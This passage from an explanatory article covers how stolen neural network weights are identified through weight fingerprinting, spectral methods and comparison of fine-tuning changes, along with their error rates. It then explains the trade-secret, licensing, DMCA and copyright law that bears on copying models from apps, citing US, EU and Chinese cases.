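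Another approach uses singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the table's rows or columns does not change these values. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) calculates them from products of two tables, so rescaling one table and compensating in the other does not change them either. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) instead works out how the thief reordered the weights. It then multiplies its p-value by the number of possible orders, because a search through so many orders will find some resemblance by chance.

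Error rates vary considerably. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines four measurements from a sample of each model's weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on singular values.

| Method | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Order of matched units (Zhu and colleagues) | 69 of 69 | Depends on the p-value the user accepts |
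| Four measurements (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Singular values | 27 of 30 | 4 of 90 |

At the last rate, comparing one model with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about 44 false accusations. Even if a test makes no errors in 107 comparisons, its true error rate could still be nearly 3%. These figures come from language models, and the rates for ResNets could differ.

Reordering also defeats three of Bin Adil and Aamir's four measurements. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that comparing weights directly became much less reliable after reordering, while methods that ignore order still worked. Comparing weights cannot detect a network trained only on the original's answers, because that network contains none of the original's weights.

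A similarity score also means little unless people know how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

### When both models started from the same public weights

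Many developers fine-tune the same public ResNet, so two apps can contain closely related weights even though neither developer copied the other. An owner therefore has to show that the suspect model contains the owner's changes. The owner can subtract the public weights from both models and compare what remains. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, changes from separate training runs point in almost unrelated directions.

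In this example, similarity is the cosine similarity with the owner's model:

| Model | Three of its weights | Similarity of the weights | Similarity of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public original | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | | |
| Owner's version | 0.53, −0.24, 0.10 | | |
| Stolen copy, trained further | 0.54, −0.25, 0.11 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Another developer's version | 0.54, −0.17, 0.09 | 0.993 | 0.00 |

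Both suspect models look copied when the owner compares their full weights, but comparing the changes in the weights clearly distinguishes them. If the thief has reordered the channels, the owner has to restore the order before making the comparison.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits taking a secret by improper means, but it expressly excludes reverse engineering from those means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. Someone who downloads an app normally and copies a readable ResNet from it therefore has a strong defence, unlike someone who breaks into a company's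 server or bribes an employee.

The owner must also show that the weights were secret before they were copied. This could be difficult if the app has millions of users and stores the model in a readable file. Encryption can help even if a skilled attacker could get around it, because it is evidence that the owner tried to keep the weights secret.

The method of copying can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court ruled that using a program to collect insurance quotes in bulk could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's owner might make the same argument against someone who copies it through millions of queries.

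### What a licence can forbid

Developers can prohibit reverse engineering in an app's licence, and a US appeals court enforced such a term in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The owner can then sue a customer who reverse engineers the app for breach of contract. It is less clear whether the breach also makes the copying a trade-secret violation. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court applying California law decided that it did not.

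EU law also lets contracts restrict reverse engineering, but with limits. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing how a program works while running it, or from decompiling it where that is essential to make other software work with it. The user may not build a substantially similar program from what they learn by decompiling.

A licence binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer passes the weights to someone else, the owner cannot sue that person for breaking the licence. The owner may still have a trade-secret claim if the recipient knew, or should have known, that the customer had obtained the weights unlawfully.

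### Breaking encryption

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The lock does not have to be hard to break, so the Act may protect an encrypted model even if its encryption is weak. The Act has exceptions for making programs work together and for some security research, but none for avoiding a licence fee.

If copyright does not cover weights, the owner has to argue that the same lock also protects something copyright does cover, such as the app's code. US appeals courts disagree about whether breaking a lock is unlawful when it does not lead to copyright infringement. *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) required a connection to infringement, while *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) did not.

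In the EU, whether breaking a model's digital lock is illegal may depend on whether the model counts as a computer program. For most copyrighted works, EU law requires member states to prohibit breaking the lock itself. For programs, the Software Directive covers only distributing tools made for breaking locks, or possessing them for commercial purposes.

### Does copyright cover weights?

US copyright may not protect a network's weights, because it requires human creativity and nobody chose the individual numbers, of which a ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone is not enough. An owner could argue that people chose the architecture, the data and the training recipe, and that copyright protects a program even after a compiler has turned it into numbers. But the compiler is translating instructions that a programmer wrote, and no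 one wrote the weights in any form before training produced them.

The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright largely does not cover weights. They also doubt that model licences are enforceable, partly because US copyright law can override contract claims that closely resemble copyright claims. Without a copyright, an owner cannot properly use a DMCA takedown notice, which is often the quickest way to get a copied app removed from a store.

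EU copyright similarly requires an author's own intellectual creation. The EU also has a separate database right, which protects investment rather than creativity, but weights fit it poorly because it covers collections of independent items that keep their value when separated, and a single weight means nothing without the others. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's highest court also ruled that money spent creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count towards the investment the right requires.

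Other parts of a stolen model may have clearer protection than the weights. A TorchScript archive contains code derived from the developer's own program, so copying the whole archive may infringe copyright in that code even if copyright does not protect the weights.

In 2025, a Beijing court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which had accused the company behind the camera app B612 of copying a model that turns people into cartoon characters. The court found that the two companies' models had closely matching structures and parameters. It based its ruling on China's unfair-competition law and avoided the copyright question.
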